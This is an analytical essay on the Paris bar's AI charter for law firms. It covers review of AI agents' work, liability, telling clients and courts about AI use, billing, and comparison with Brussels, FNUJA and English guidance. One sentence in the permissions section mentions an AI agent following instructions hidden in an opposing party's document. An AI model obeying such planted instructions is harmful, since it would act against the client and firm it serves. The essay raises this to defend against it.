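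Adding an earlier stop for review, after the research, would be better. Suppose the agent's research turns up a decision approving three months' notice in a similar case, but the decision doesn't exist. If the associate checks the agent's five main authorities before it starts writing, she loses a few minutes. If she finds the problem in the finished letter, most of the reasoning may depend on that decision, and she will be under pressure to save what she can before six o'clock. The CNB warns of complacency towards automation, which a polished letter and a deadline make more likely.

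Article 12 covers content, but an agent also takes actions. It could enter the wrong appeal deadline in the calendar, move a document to another client's folder or delete a file it wrongly identifies as a duplicate. These results don't go to a client or a court, so there is no obvious moment to review them. The general duty of human control in article 5 applies but gives no details. A firm should require a person to confirm every change to a deadline and every action that can't easily be reversed.

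The charter gives little detail on permissions. Article 4 has lawyers log in with their professional credentials. If an AI agent works through an associate's account, it can open anything and write to anyone that she can, and the firm may be unable to tell her actions from the agent's in its logs. The agent should have its own account, limited to the file it is working on. This also reduces the damage if the agent follows instructions hidden in a document from the other side.

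The charter also doesn't require the firm to keep the agent's instructions, the sources it used, the draft it produced or the name of the person who approved the letter. Article 10 gives logging as one example of a security measure, and the monitoring in article 11 is optional. If the client complains three years later, the associate will want these records to show what she checked.

Confidentiality is a reason to delete prompts quickly, but a firm may need a record of its checks if a client sues. French law generally gives clients five years to sue, and for a lawyer who represented them in court the period runs from the end of the work. A short note in the client's file would meet both needs better than keeping every conversation on a supplier's server. It could list the authorities the associate opened, the changes she made and the time she approved the letter.

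### Who answers to the injured client

If the associate skips the check and the client relies on the advice, the client gives three months' notice and has to pay the distributor €200,000. With a proper notice period, it would have lost €50,000 on a relationship it no longer wanted, so the bad advice has cost it €150,000.

Article 12 makes the lawyer, whether associate or partner, "solely responsible" for the final content, and using AI neither excuses nor reduces that responsibility. Even so, when an associate writes a letter for one of the firm's clients, the client can claim against the lawyer or firm the associate was working for, because article 131 of the decree of 27 November 1991 makes a lawyer civilly liable for professional acts that associates carry out on that lawyer's behalf.

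The charter can't change this, because the client never signed it. Read as a whole, article 12 isn't meant to change it either. It first states that using AI doesn't alter the usual rules of professional liability, and its fourth paragraph acknowledges that a lawyer's work can make the firm liable to the client. "Solely" is best read as meaning that a lawyer can't share the blame with a machine. The bar should have written that, because an associate who signs the current text could reasonably think she is taking on the firm's share of the liability as well.

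After paying the client, the firm might try to use the word against her and claim the money back, arguing that she had accepted sole responsibility. She would have a good defence, because the same article preserves the ordinary rules, which make the firm answerable for her work. She might also show that the firm set the deadline and gave her an agent able to send email. Still, a firm that doesn't intend to pursue its associates should say so in its version of the charter, and an associate should ask about this before signing.

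A lawyer who uses the firm's AI tool to advise her own client is normally responsible for that advice herself, because Article 131 covers only acts on another lawyer's behalf.

Whoever the defendant is, the client has to prove a fault and a loss that it caused. A client can easily prove that an invented citation is a fault, but it often causes no loss. In the case AFP describes, the judge granted part of the motion despite the false quotations. When a client loses a lawsuit because of a lawyer's mistake, French courts compensate the lost chance of winning rather than the whole amount at stake. A client who had a 40% chance of recovering €100,000 would get about €40,000.

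The charter may help the client because it records what the firm considered necessary, and a judge could take that into account when deciding whether the lawyer had been careful. Since 2006 the Cour de cassation has also allowed people outside a contract to rely on a breach that caused them loss, which could matter if the client sued the associate personally. A firm that adopts a strict charter and ignores it may therefore be worse off than one that never had a charter. If the firm follows its charter, its records will help show that it was careful, though they won't excuse citing a non-existent decision in the final letter.

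The bar doubted in its white paper that a firm could validly limit its liability in the fee agreement. The CNB goes further and states that the EU's Court of Justice found such a clause unfair to a consumer in January 2015, in case C-537/13. That overstates the judgment, which arose from a fee dispute and held that EU law on unfair terms applies to lawyers' standard contracts with consumers. French consumer law is a better authority against these clauses, because it bans terms that remove or reduce a consumer's right to compensation when a professional breaches an obligation. Business clients have less protection, so a liability cap might be valid in a contract with a large company, but a firm would be unwise to count on it.

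The charter doesn't mention insurance. Before letting an AI agent contact clients or change deadlines, a firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers mistakes in work that no lawyer reviewed.

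## Informing clients and courts, and charging for AI-assisted work

The charter has no clause on telling clients or courts about AI use, or on setting fees for AI-assisted work. Article 12 mentions clients and courts only as recipients of content that a lawyer must check first.

The bar knew that some of these questions were open. In the May 2026 strategy report, Mahassen and colleagues wrote that AI calls certain ethical rules into question and that the bar would have to think about client information and billing in particular. A March conference programme from the Ordre des avocats au Conseil d'État et à la Cour de cassation (2026) had also listed client relations and the billing of working time as needing special care.

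The omission is defensible, because the charter is a contract between a firm and its lawyers, and clients don't sign it. But without a common rule, one associate may tell a client about the firm's AI tool while another avoids the subject.

### Whether to tell the client

Lawyers disagree about whether they should tell clients that they use AI, and the CNB guide describes both views. Some compare AI tools to the legal databases that lawyers have long used without announcing it. Others argue that loyalty to clients includes telling them how the lawyer pursues the agreed goals. In October 2024, Christiane Féral-Schuhl, a former president of the CNB, ruled out any use of AI without full transparency towards clients and colleagues. The Union internationale des avocats (UIA), an international lawyers' association, also wants lawyers to tell clients that they use AI, for what purposes and with what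 precautions.

The database comparison works well for abstract legal questions. If a lawyer asks a tool how courts calculate notice periods, the client has little more reason to be told than if the lawyer had searched a database. The comparison works less well once the tool reads the client's file or drafts the advice, because the file may then go to a supplier the client has never heard of. Still, loyalty can't require lawyers to disclose every piece of software they use, including spellcheckers.

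The CNB lets lawyers decide whether to tell clients that they use AI, and says they should consider the context, the type of case and the client's expectations. It worries that total transparency could limit lawyers' independence in choosing how to work. That worry seems overstated, because telling a client about a tool doesn't give the client a veto. If the client objects, the lawyer can agree to work without the tool, renegotiate the price or decline the case.

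The guide is firmer about disclosing AI use when a client asks how the lawyer works. Its main text calls it "relevant" to mention AI in that case, while its summary requires it. The summary's rule is better, because a lawyer who evades a client's direct question is not being loyal.

The CNB requires a firm to get clients' consent before training an in-house AI system on their data. This requirement means little unless clients know that the information may stay in the model after the case ends.

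A firm that lets a chatbot answer general questions from current or prospective clients has to make clear that they are dealing with an AI system. That may not be enough, because people don't always keep to general questions. Someone who has just lost her job may type in the whole story, including her employer's name. The firm should either ask visitors to leave out such details or run the chatbot on a system it would trust with a client's file.

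The Ordre des avocats aux Conseils sets out a GDPR duty to tell clients how a tool uses their personal data, which further limits the lawyer's choice. A privacy notice that lists software suppliers among the recipients of client data might largely meet this duty, but few clients would learn from it that their lawyer uses AI. The simplest policy is to tell every client about the use of AI at the start, and again before any use they wouldn't expect, such as running a recorded meeting through a transcription tool.

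### AI clauses in fee agreements

The CNB suggests a clause for lawyers' fee agreements. It informs the client that the lawyer may use AI tools, in an occasional and controlled way, to help with tasks such as legal research, document analysis and first drafts. Under the clause, the tools provide only technical assistance, and the lawyer keeps full control of the work and responsibility for it. The lawyer also promises to respect secrecy, professional rules and data protection law, and not to send confidential or sensitive information to a tool that lacks sufficient confidentiality guarantees.

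A firm should adapt the clause before using it. The word "occasional" would be untrue at a firm whose lawyers use AI on every file. The clause doesn't mention fees, explain how a client can object, or cover consent to AI training, which the firm would have to obtain separately. It also doesn't protect the lawyer from claims because, as the guide points out, informing the client doesn't limit the lawyer's liability.

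The client signs the fee agreement, so the client can directly enforce the promises the firm makes in it. If an associate pastes a confidential letter into a public chatbot, she breaks the firm's promise to the client as well as her own promise to the firm.

Copying the CNB's wording doesn't exempt a firm from consumer law. The Spanish text of the EU ruling on lawyers' standard contracts, the Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea's *Sentencia de 15 de enero de 2015, Asunto C-537/13* (2015), states that standard terms become part of the contract because the lawyer chooses to use them, even if a professional body wrote them. If a term is ambiguous, the court must prefer the reading that favours the consumer, so a private client could hold a firm to the word "occasional".

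Mahassen and colleagues raise the idea of including an AI charter in fee agreements. If a firm attached its whole signed charter, its internal rules could become promises to clients. A client could then complain that the firm had missed a tool's annual review, and the firm might need clients' agreement each time it revised the charter. A short clause written for clients seems better.

### Telling the court

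The CNB sees no duty to tell judges about AI use. It reasons that the lawyer has necessarily checked, reread and corrected the tool's answers, so the documents that reach the court should be as good as those prepared without AI. It adds that no rule requires lawyers to say what human, technological or documentary means they used to prepare a case.

The Ordre des avocats aux Conseils recommendation notes that a general duty to inform judges is not currently on the agenda. Neither the administrative courts' AI charter nor the Cour de cassation's 2025 report on AI specifically addresses the question. The recommendation, however, encourages the supreme courts and their bar to consider common guidelines.

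The word "necessarily" is too optimistic, as the cases in Orléans and Bordeaux show. But a duty to disclose AI use wouldn't have helped the judges there much, because a lawyer who doesn't look up a decision may not fill in a disclosure form carefully either. If nearly every filing carried the same statement, judges would soon stop noticing it. The CNB's position is therefore reasonable for legal argument.

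Evidence is different because a witness statement is valuable as the witness's own account. A lawyer who checks the facts may still miss that an AI tool has made a hesitant witness sound certain.

The Irish High Court issued a rule for this on 29 July 2026, eight days after the Paris vote, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* (2026). It applies to court documents prepared after 1 September, even in older cases. The Court of Appeal's own direction, CA 16, took effect on the same day, according to the Courts Service of Ireland's *New Practice Directions on the responsible use of Gen AI* (2026).

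Affidavits and witness statements in the Irish High Court must declare that generative AI "has not been used for the purposes of generating the substantive content", as Arthur Cox's *Responsible Use of Gen AI in Court Documents* (2026) explains. The declaration goes in one of the opening paragraphs, according to the Dublin Solicitors Bar Association's *New High Court Practice Direction HC142* (2026). The court doesn't require people to disclose every use of generative AI.

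An Irish judge can also order the person presenting any court document to disclose whether they used generative AI, according to Irish Legal News' *New practice directions on the use of gen AI in courts* (2026). Browne Jacobson's *Irish High Court issues practice direction on use of GenAI* (2026) says people should be ready to describe the nature and extent of that use, and can't rely on a tool to verify its own output. Lawyers in Irish cases therefore need to keep some record of how they used AI, even for ordinary pleadings.

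A Paris firm could easily overlook this. Suppose a supplier sues a French company in Dublin, and a Paris associate interviews the company's warehouse manager. She has an approved AI tool turn her notes into a witness statement, then revises every line. Article 6 of the charter permits AI drafts that a lawyer fully revises, but the manager probably couldn't truthfully make the Irish declaration. The associate should write the statement from the manager's own words without generative AI.

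England is considering a similar approach. The Civil Justice Council's *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposes declarations of AI use essentially only where AI has generated evidence, not for administrative uses such as transcription or spellchecking. For trial witness statements, the proposed declaration would rule out using AI even to rephrase the witness's evidence, according to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* (2026). The council's June update found a strong consensus that existing professional duties are enough for pleadings, which is close to the CNB's view.

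French civil courts traditionally expect witnesses to write their statements by hand, but a witness can copy out a chatbot's text. A declaration limited to evidence would be a useful addition to French procedure. In the meantime, a firm can use article 6 to prohibit its lawyers from writing or rephrasing a witness's account with generative AI.

### What a fee can reflect

Under article 10 of the law of 31 December 1971, fees take account of the client's wealth, the difficulty of the case, the lawyer's expenses and reputation, and the work done. Article 11 of the RIN gives a longer list, which the CNB guide reproduces. The list includes the time spent, the research, the interests at stake, the firm's overheads, the lawyer's experience and the result. Time is only one factor, so a 70% cut in hours doesn't require a 70% cut in the fee.

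The CNB says AI can lower fees by saving time or raise them because the tools cost money. It wants lawyers to set fees in a balanced and transparent way, taking account of the time saved, the cost of the technology and the lawyer's responsibility for the content. This fits poorly with its advice on informing clients, because a lawyer can hardly be transparent about the time AI saved without mentioning AI.

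In a December 2025 presentation, the Conseil national des barreaux (2025) described how AI is speeding up the move from billing for time to billing for value. It listed pricing models including fixed prices, success fees, subscriptions and capped hourly billing. French law limits success fees in litigation by prohibiting fees that depend entirely on the outcome.

### A ten-hour task done in three

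The figures in this example are illustrative and exclude VAT. A lawyer who charges €250 an hour used to spend ten hours reviewing a set of contracts and writing a report. With AI, the job takes three hours: half an hour to prepare the documents, an hour and a half to check the results and an hour to finish the report. The share of the AI subscription attributed to the job is €40.

| Billing method | Client pays | Firm keeps after tool cost | Per hour worked |
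|---|---|---|---|
| By the hour, without AI | €2,500 | €2,500 | €250 |
| By the hour, with AI | €750 | €710 | €237 |
| Old fixed price of €2,500, with AI | €2,500 | €2,460 | €820 |
| New fixed price of €1,500, with AI | €1,500 | €1,460 | €487 |

With hourly billing, the client saves €1,750. The firm's income from the task falls sharply, but if it can sell the seven hours it saved at the same rate, it ends up with €2,460, only €40 less than before. If the firm charges the old fixed price, it keeps the whole benefit. With a fixed price of €1,500, the client saves €1,000 and the firm earns nearly twice as much per hour as it did without AI.

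The lawyer can't bill ten hours for three hours' work. To earn €2,500 from three hours, the lawyer would need a rate of about €833 an hour, which the client would have to accept in advance. The firm could charge the €40 separately if the fee agreement allows it, but not if the hourly rate already covers software, because the client would then pay for it twice.

Checking the tool's output is work on the client's case, so the lawyer can bill for it. If the tool makes so many mistakes that checking takes four hours, an hourly client pays €1,375 instead of €750, while under a fixed price the firm is not paid for the extra time. However, a fixed price gives the firm a financial reason to check less. At €1,500, cutting an hour of checks raises the firm's earnings from €487 to €730 an hour. A firm that moves to fixed prices should therefore set minimum checks for each type of task.

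The old fixed price isn't necessarily unfair, since the client gets the report at the agreed price, and the difficulty and stakes haven't changed. But a lawyer who expects to spend three hours would mislead the client by justifying €2,500 with an estimate of ten.

Estimates matter especially when the client is a consumer. In a Lithuanian case, a lawyer's contracts stated a rate of €100 an hour, with no further details about the cost. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-395/21* (2023), such a term isn't in plain, intelligible language unless the consumer receives enough information beforehand to assess the approximate total cost. The lawyer could provide an estimate of the hours, or promise regular bills or reports showing the hours worked. An unclear term isn't automatically unfair unless national law makes it so, but if a court finds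 it unfair, the lawyer may receive no fee. Firms should therefore base their estimates on the hours they expect to work with AI.

Clients can contest a bill if it seems excessive for the work or differs from what they agreed, according to the consumer association UFC-Que Choisir's guide *Litige avec un avocat quels sont vos droits* (2025). The profession's consumer mediator can only seek a friendly settlement, whereas the bâtonnier rules on the dispute, and that ruling can be appealed to the first president of the court of appeal. The Paris bâtonnier may therefore have to decide what three hours of AI-assisted work are worth before the bar has decided its own position. A time record that lists the checking separately would help the firm defend its bill.

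### When clients put legal advice into a chatbot

The CNB recommends that lawyers warn clients about submitting their lawyer's documents or advice to an AI tool. The tool may not keep the material confidential, and it may misinterpret the advice or add errors that damage the case. The CNB also warns that people named in the documents could take legal action against the client if the AI reuses the text. For a private client, this last risk seems fairly remote.

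Professional secrecy binds the lawyer, not the client, so a client who uses a chatbot this way breaks no professional rule, and the warning therefore has to be persuasive. Suppose a lawyer sends a client a memo advising her to accept €60,000 and explaining the weak points in her claim. She pastes it into a free chatbot and asks whether she could get more. The chatbot's supplier now has a list of the weaknesses in her case, and the chatbot, which doesn't have the evidence, may encourage her to reject a good offer.

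The CNB's clause for fee agreements covers only the lawyer's use of AI, so a firm has to add this warning itself. Clients will probably forget a line they read months earlier, so the lawyer should repeat it when emailing the memo. A half-page summary in plain language and an offer to talk it through may work even better, because the client may turn to a chatbot only to understand what her lawyer wrote.

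## How other bars' texts differ

Lawyers' organisations in Belgium, France and England have written their own texts on AI. The closest to the Paris charter is the model charter for firms that OFABB, the French-speaking order of the Brussels bar, published in March 2026. In France, the young lawyers' federation, FNUJA, had adopted its *Charte d'intégration et d'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) for firms and their associates a year earlier. The Collège de déontologie issued its recommendation for supreme court lawyers on 2 April 2026. Barristers in England and Wales, who mainly argue cases and write legal opinions, have had the Bar Standards Board's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026) since 18 May.

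| Text | People covered | Choice of tools | Telling clients | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreau de Paris | The firm's lawyers | One of three regimes, chosen by the firm | No clause | A contract, once signed |
| OFABB | Everyone in the firm, including support staff | A list kept by the firm | A general duty of transparency under the GDPR | Internal rules, once the firm adopts them |
| FNUJA | Mainly firms and their associates | No procedure | AI use must be "transparent", but to whom is unclear | A reference tool without strict obligations |
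| Collège de déontologie | Lawyers at the supreme courts | Each lawyer checks a tool before choosing it | When a client's personal data go into a tool | Advice on binding ethical rules |
| Bar Standards Board | Self-employed and employed barristers | Each barrister or organisation, under the rule on outsourcing | When AI materially affects the service | An explanation of enforceable rules |

### The Brussels model charter

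The Brussels charter is also voluntary. The bar's council drew it up, and the Barreau de Bruxelles' *Rapport d’activité* (2026) presents it to firms as an example.

The Brussels text has a simpler approval system than the Paris charter. The firm keeps a list of authorised tools, and any other tool is unauthorised unless management or the AI officer approves it for a particular case. Under the most permissive of the three Paris regimes, a lawyer may arguably use an online tool that nobody at the firm has looked at.

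OFABB also tells firms to consider whether a tool suits the work, and firms may test how reliable its answers are in the relevant area of law. The Paris charter's audit covers security, confidentiality, the GDPR and professional ethics, so a tool could plausibly pass it and still answer employment law questions poorly.

The Brussels charter is weaker on what lawyers may enter. It lists the material that calls for care, including privileged documents, personal data, pleadings and information about judges or opponents. Users then weigh the tool's guarantees against the sensitivity of the material, and limit or pseudonymise the material where necessary. They must not enter it if the guarantees are inadequate. This avoids the contradictions between articles 5 and 6 of the Paris text, but it leaves a difficult judgement to each user. A secretary can't be expected to assess a supplier's contract.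 A firm could solve this by stating in its list of tools what information users may enter into each one.

Staff may prepare work with AI, but a lawyer competent in the field must reread and approve anything that leaves the firm. The Paris charter instead requires each user to check AI output, whether or not they know the subject well enough to spot a mistake.

People in the firm must also tell colleagues which parts of a document they produced with AI. If a trainee uses a tool for two paragraphs of a note on a commercial lease, she marks them before passing the note on, so the partner knows which parts to check most carefully. This is the most useful clause Paris firms could borrow, and following it takes almost no effort.

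OFABB's incident clause is also better than the Paris charter's. Anyone who notices that a document with significant AI errors has left the firm, or who suspects a data leak, must tell the AI officer without delay. The Paris charter requires lawyers to report "any difficulty" in using AI, which is broad enough to cover a false citation in a filed brief but doesn't mention that case. OFABB also encourages firms to discuss near misses at internal meetings.

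The Brussels charter takes effect when the firm adopts it. New arrivals receive a copy and undertake to comply, but the firm doesn't need signatures from people who already work there, and it can update the text by telling them. A Paris firm must collect new signatures after every substantial revision, which takes much longer. However, a Brussels firm has less proof that a particular person accepted the rules, and a self-employed associate might dispute a rule she never agreed to. The Brussels charter allows "internal measures" against people who break it but doesn't specify any.

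This method also works better for lawyers who practise alone, though they would still have nobody else to reread their work.

Brussels lawyers have had free access to an AI assistant, jef.chat, since the start of the 2025 judicial year. The Barreau de Bruxelles reports that more than 2,400 of them have tried it. A bar that supplies a tool can do much of the vetting that small firms struggle with, although each firm must still decide whether to add it to its list.

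### The young lawyers' charter

FNUJA wrote its charter for the relationship between a firm and its associates, and the firm makes most of the promises. It undertakes to train associates regularly, set up procedures for rereading AI output, carry out audits and ask for feedback. The Paris charter instead places most duties on the lawyers who use the tools.

The federation expects associates to use the firm's shared AI tools for their own clients as well as the firm's. It mentions this as a benefit of sharing tools, not as a right, but this still gives an associate a better argument for such use than the Paris text does, since that text leaves unclear whether the charter covers her own clients. A firm adapting the Paris model could add a sentence saying whether it does.

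The young lawyers' charter, however, is thin as a set of rules. It describes four families of tools (research, file management, drafting and internal communication) but has no procedure for approving any of them. It requires respect for professional secrecy and the GDPR without explaining whether an associate may upload a client's contract. It also states that it creates no strict obligations, but uses words such as "imperative" and "must" in several recommendations. An associate whose firm never organised the promised training would have trouble relying on the charter.

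FNUJA also expects AI to help associates acquire skills faster. That may be true of associates who compare their own drafts with the tool's, but those who only correct the tool's drafts could easily learn more slowly. The charter doesn't address this possibility.

### The recommendation for supreme court lawyers

The Collège de déontologie starts from the existing code of ethics for these lawyers. The code has no rules specific to AI, but the Collège considers the code's general duties broad enough to cover AI. The recommendation explains what the duties concerning secrecy, independence, quality, courts and clients each require.

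The Collège concludes that nobody may oblige a supreme court lawyer to use AI, because the lawyer chooses the arguments and has to remain in control of how they are written. The Paris charter sets conditions for lawyers who want to use AI but doesn't deal with those who would rather not. If a partner orders an associate to produce all her first drafts with a chatbot, the associate could borrow the Collège's reasoning. It would only partly help her, because it protects the lawyer who runs the case and she works under that lawyer's direction.

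The recommendation is also stricter about supervision. A lawyer who allows associates to use AI must train them, warn both associates and employees about confidentiality, and always check the results. Under the Paris charter, a partner has a personal duty to check AI content only when using it or passing it on.

Its distinction between open and closed systems is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for who owns the servers. A space reserved for the firm on an American company's cloud would count as closed, despite the CLOUD Act. Lawyers would have to catch this problem by following the separate recommendation to check a tool's confidentiality and security before choosing it.

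### The English guidance and the outsourcing rule

The Bar Standards Board regulates barristers independently of their representative body, the Bar Council. *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* (Taddia, 2026) describes it as the first major legal regulator in England and Wales to issue detailed guidance on AI. In its announcement, the Bar Standards Board (2026) cited the growing use of AI, recent cases of misuse and the High Court's judgment in *Ayinde*, which concerned lawyers who had put false citations before the courts.

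The guidance creates no new rules. The Bar Standards Board derives each recommendation from a duty in its Handbook, the barristers' rulebook, and names that duty under the recommendation. It uses "must", "should" and "we encourage" for different degrees of obligation, though not always consistently. For example, in one heading the Board encourages all barristers to maintain a basic knowledge of AI, but in the text below it says they "should", so a barrister who never uses AI can't easily tell how much is expected.

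The guidance's most important step is to treat the use of AI as outsourcing. Under an existing Handbook rule, rC86, barristers who outsource support services remain responsible for the work, and their arrangement with the supplier must protect confidentiality and ensure that the supplier handles personal data only as they instruct. The Bar Standards Board applies this rule to AI for both legal and administrative work. A free public chatbot is therefore usually unsuitable for client work, because its terms are unlikely to meet these conditions. The rule covers barristers who practise alone, and it applies without anyone having to sign anything.

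The guidance also helps barristers judge risk by considering together what the work is for, how they use the tool, and which tool it is.

| | Likely low risk | Likely medium risk | Likely high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meeting reminders | Preliminary research, general client work | Court submissions, work for vulnerable clients |
| Use | Spelling and small edits | Legal research | Drafting, automated actions |
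| Tool | Spellchecker with sufficient data protection | Legal AI tool, or a general one in a secure environment | Agentic AI, or a general tool without adequate data protection |

The English regulator's approach is more helpful than the Paris charter's lists of permitted and prohibited uses, because the same use can carry very different risks. A firm might use AI to summarise a published judgment for a training session or an asylum seeker's interview for a hearing. The regulator would treat the second with much more care, partly because it warns of bias in areas of law such as immigration. It suggests removing signs of protected characteristics, such as race or religion, from prompts where possible.

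The regulator says barristers should treat agentic AI with "absolute caution", though they may automate some simple administrative tasks, such as reminders about missing documents, under strict controls. "Absolute caution" gives little practical help to a barrister who wants an agent to search case law without sending anything to anyone. The Paris charter's general duty of human control isn't much more specific.

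The Bar Standards Board is more precise than the French texts about when to tell clients that AI is being used. Barristers must be open about AI when it materially affects the nature or scope of their service. Likely examples in the guidance are AI that is integral to the work and cases where another party will process the client's data. A barrister who has an online tool summarise 400 pages of medical records should tell the client, but she probably doesn't need to mention using it only to correct the spelling in a meeting invitation. The data-processing example is very wide, though, since most online AI tools send what they receive to another company.

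Self-employed barristers share offices and staff in chambers, and two members of the same chambers can represent opposing sides. The guidance therefore warns that a shared AI assistant could let one barrister infer the other's confidential information. It also warns about legal professional privilege, which protects advice from disclosure in court proceedings. The regulator cites a 2026 tribunal decision, *Munir*, according to which uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT waives privilege. A careless prompt could therefore deprive a client of that protection and expose the barrister to discipline.

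### Whether existing standards are enough

The Bar Council, which represents nearly 18,000 barristers, argued in April 2026 that court documents drafted by lawyers need no extra AI rules. It was responding to the Civil Justice Council's consultation on AI in court documents.

Barristers must already act honestly, avoid misleading the court and put forward only properly arguable points. These duties apply whether the barrister, a colleague or a machine wrote the first draft. If a document names a lawyer who takes responsibility for it, the court knows whom to hold to account. A further rule would repeat these duties and complicate them.

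The Bar Council also doubts that anyone could write such a rule well, because "AI" has no clear and workable definition. Research services such as Westlaw increasingly include AI functions, and barristers have never had to tell a judge that they used Westlaw. If the courts insist on a declaration, the Bar Council would prefer one about the quality of the document rather than the software used, stating that the lawyer has checked that the references exist, are accurate and are relevant.

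The Bar Council still accepts that at least some rules, practice directions or guidance are necessary, since courts can't be sure that even lawyers understand AI. It supports the proposed declaration for trial witness statements and wants the same approach for other witness statements. It also reports a concern among barristers that having experts declare their use of AI could distract from the more important question of whether they reached an independent opinion.

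The Association of Costs Lawyers takes the opposite view in *ACL*, calling for declarations of AI use in all court documents, including those by unregulated costs draftspersons and people without a lawyer. The Bar Council's argument doesn't cover these two groups, because professional duties don't bind people outside the profession. The Bar Council limited its answers to cases with legal representation and acknowledged that people representing themselves need separate consideration.

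The Bar Council is right that another duty to be accurate would add little for lawyers' own legal arguments. But a general duty doesn't specify which contract terms a barrister should look for, or who at a firm should approve a tool. The lawyers in *Ayinde* already had professional duties. The Bar Council welcomed the regulator's guidance in May, which suggests that it objects to new court rules more than to detailed explanations of the old ones.

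### Contract, guidance or enforceable rule

A contract inside the firm is the best of these designs for assigning tasks and for proving that each lawyer knew the rules. But the firm has to enforce it, and a partner may be reluctant to pursue an associate whose shortcut saved the firm money.

General guidance covers a whole profession and is easy to revise, but it often doesn't assign specific tasks to anyone. For example, a firm can agree with the whole young lawyers' charter without changing its practices.

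Enforceable rules apply even to firms and sole practitioners that would never adopt a charter. They work best when the forbidden conduct is easy to describe, as in the Irish High Court's direction on witness statements. They work less well for choosing software, because a rule detailed enough to be useful would soon be out of date. The English regulator sensibly combines an enforceable general rule with detailed advice that it can revise.

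The CNB or the Paris bar could similarly state that article 2.3 of the RIN, on outsiders who work with lawyers, applies to AI suppliers, and list the contract terms they expect. This would probably not require a new rule, and firms could still use the charter to decide who checks those terms.

### Features found only in the Paris charter

Of the five texts, only the Paris charter requires a new review when a change of ownership may expose a tool to an extraterritorial access law. Under the English guidance, barristers should consider whether data leave the United Kingdom, but this would not alert them to the sale of a host whose servers stay where they are. A firm under the Brussels charter could remove the tool from its list after such a sale, but nothing in that charter would prompt the firm to check for one.

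The minimum of one review a year is also unique to Paris. OFABB expects firms to keep their lists up to date but sets no interval, and the young lawyers' charter only suggests a committee to evaluate new tools regularly. A fixed interval is valuable because AI suppliers change their products often and a busy firm may otherwise never check them.

The Paris charter is also the only one to require each person to sign before any use of AI and again after each substantial revision. This is the least attractive of its distinctive features. Signatures provide good evidence, but Brussels covers more people with less paperwork by adopting rules for everyone and having newcomers commit to them.

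The Bar Standards Board also asks barristers to consider, before adopting a tool, what would happen to their data if the supplier went out of business or stopped supporting the tool. The Paris charter provides for the sale of a supplier but not for its closure. A firm could add this question to its initial audit.
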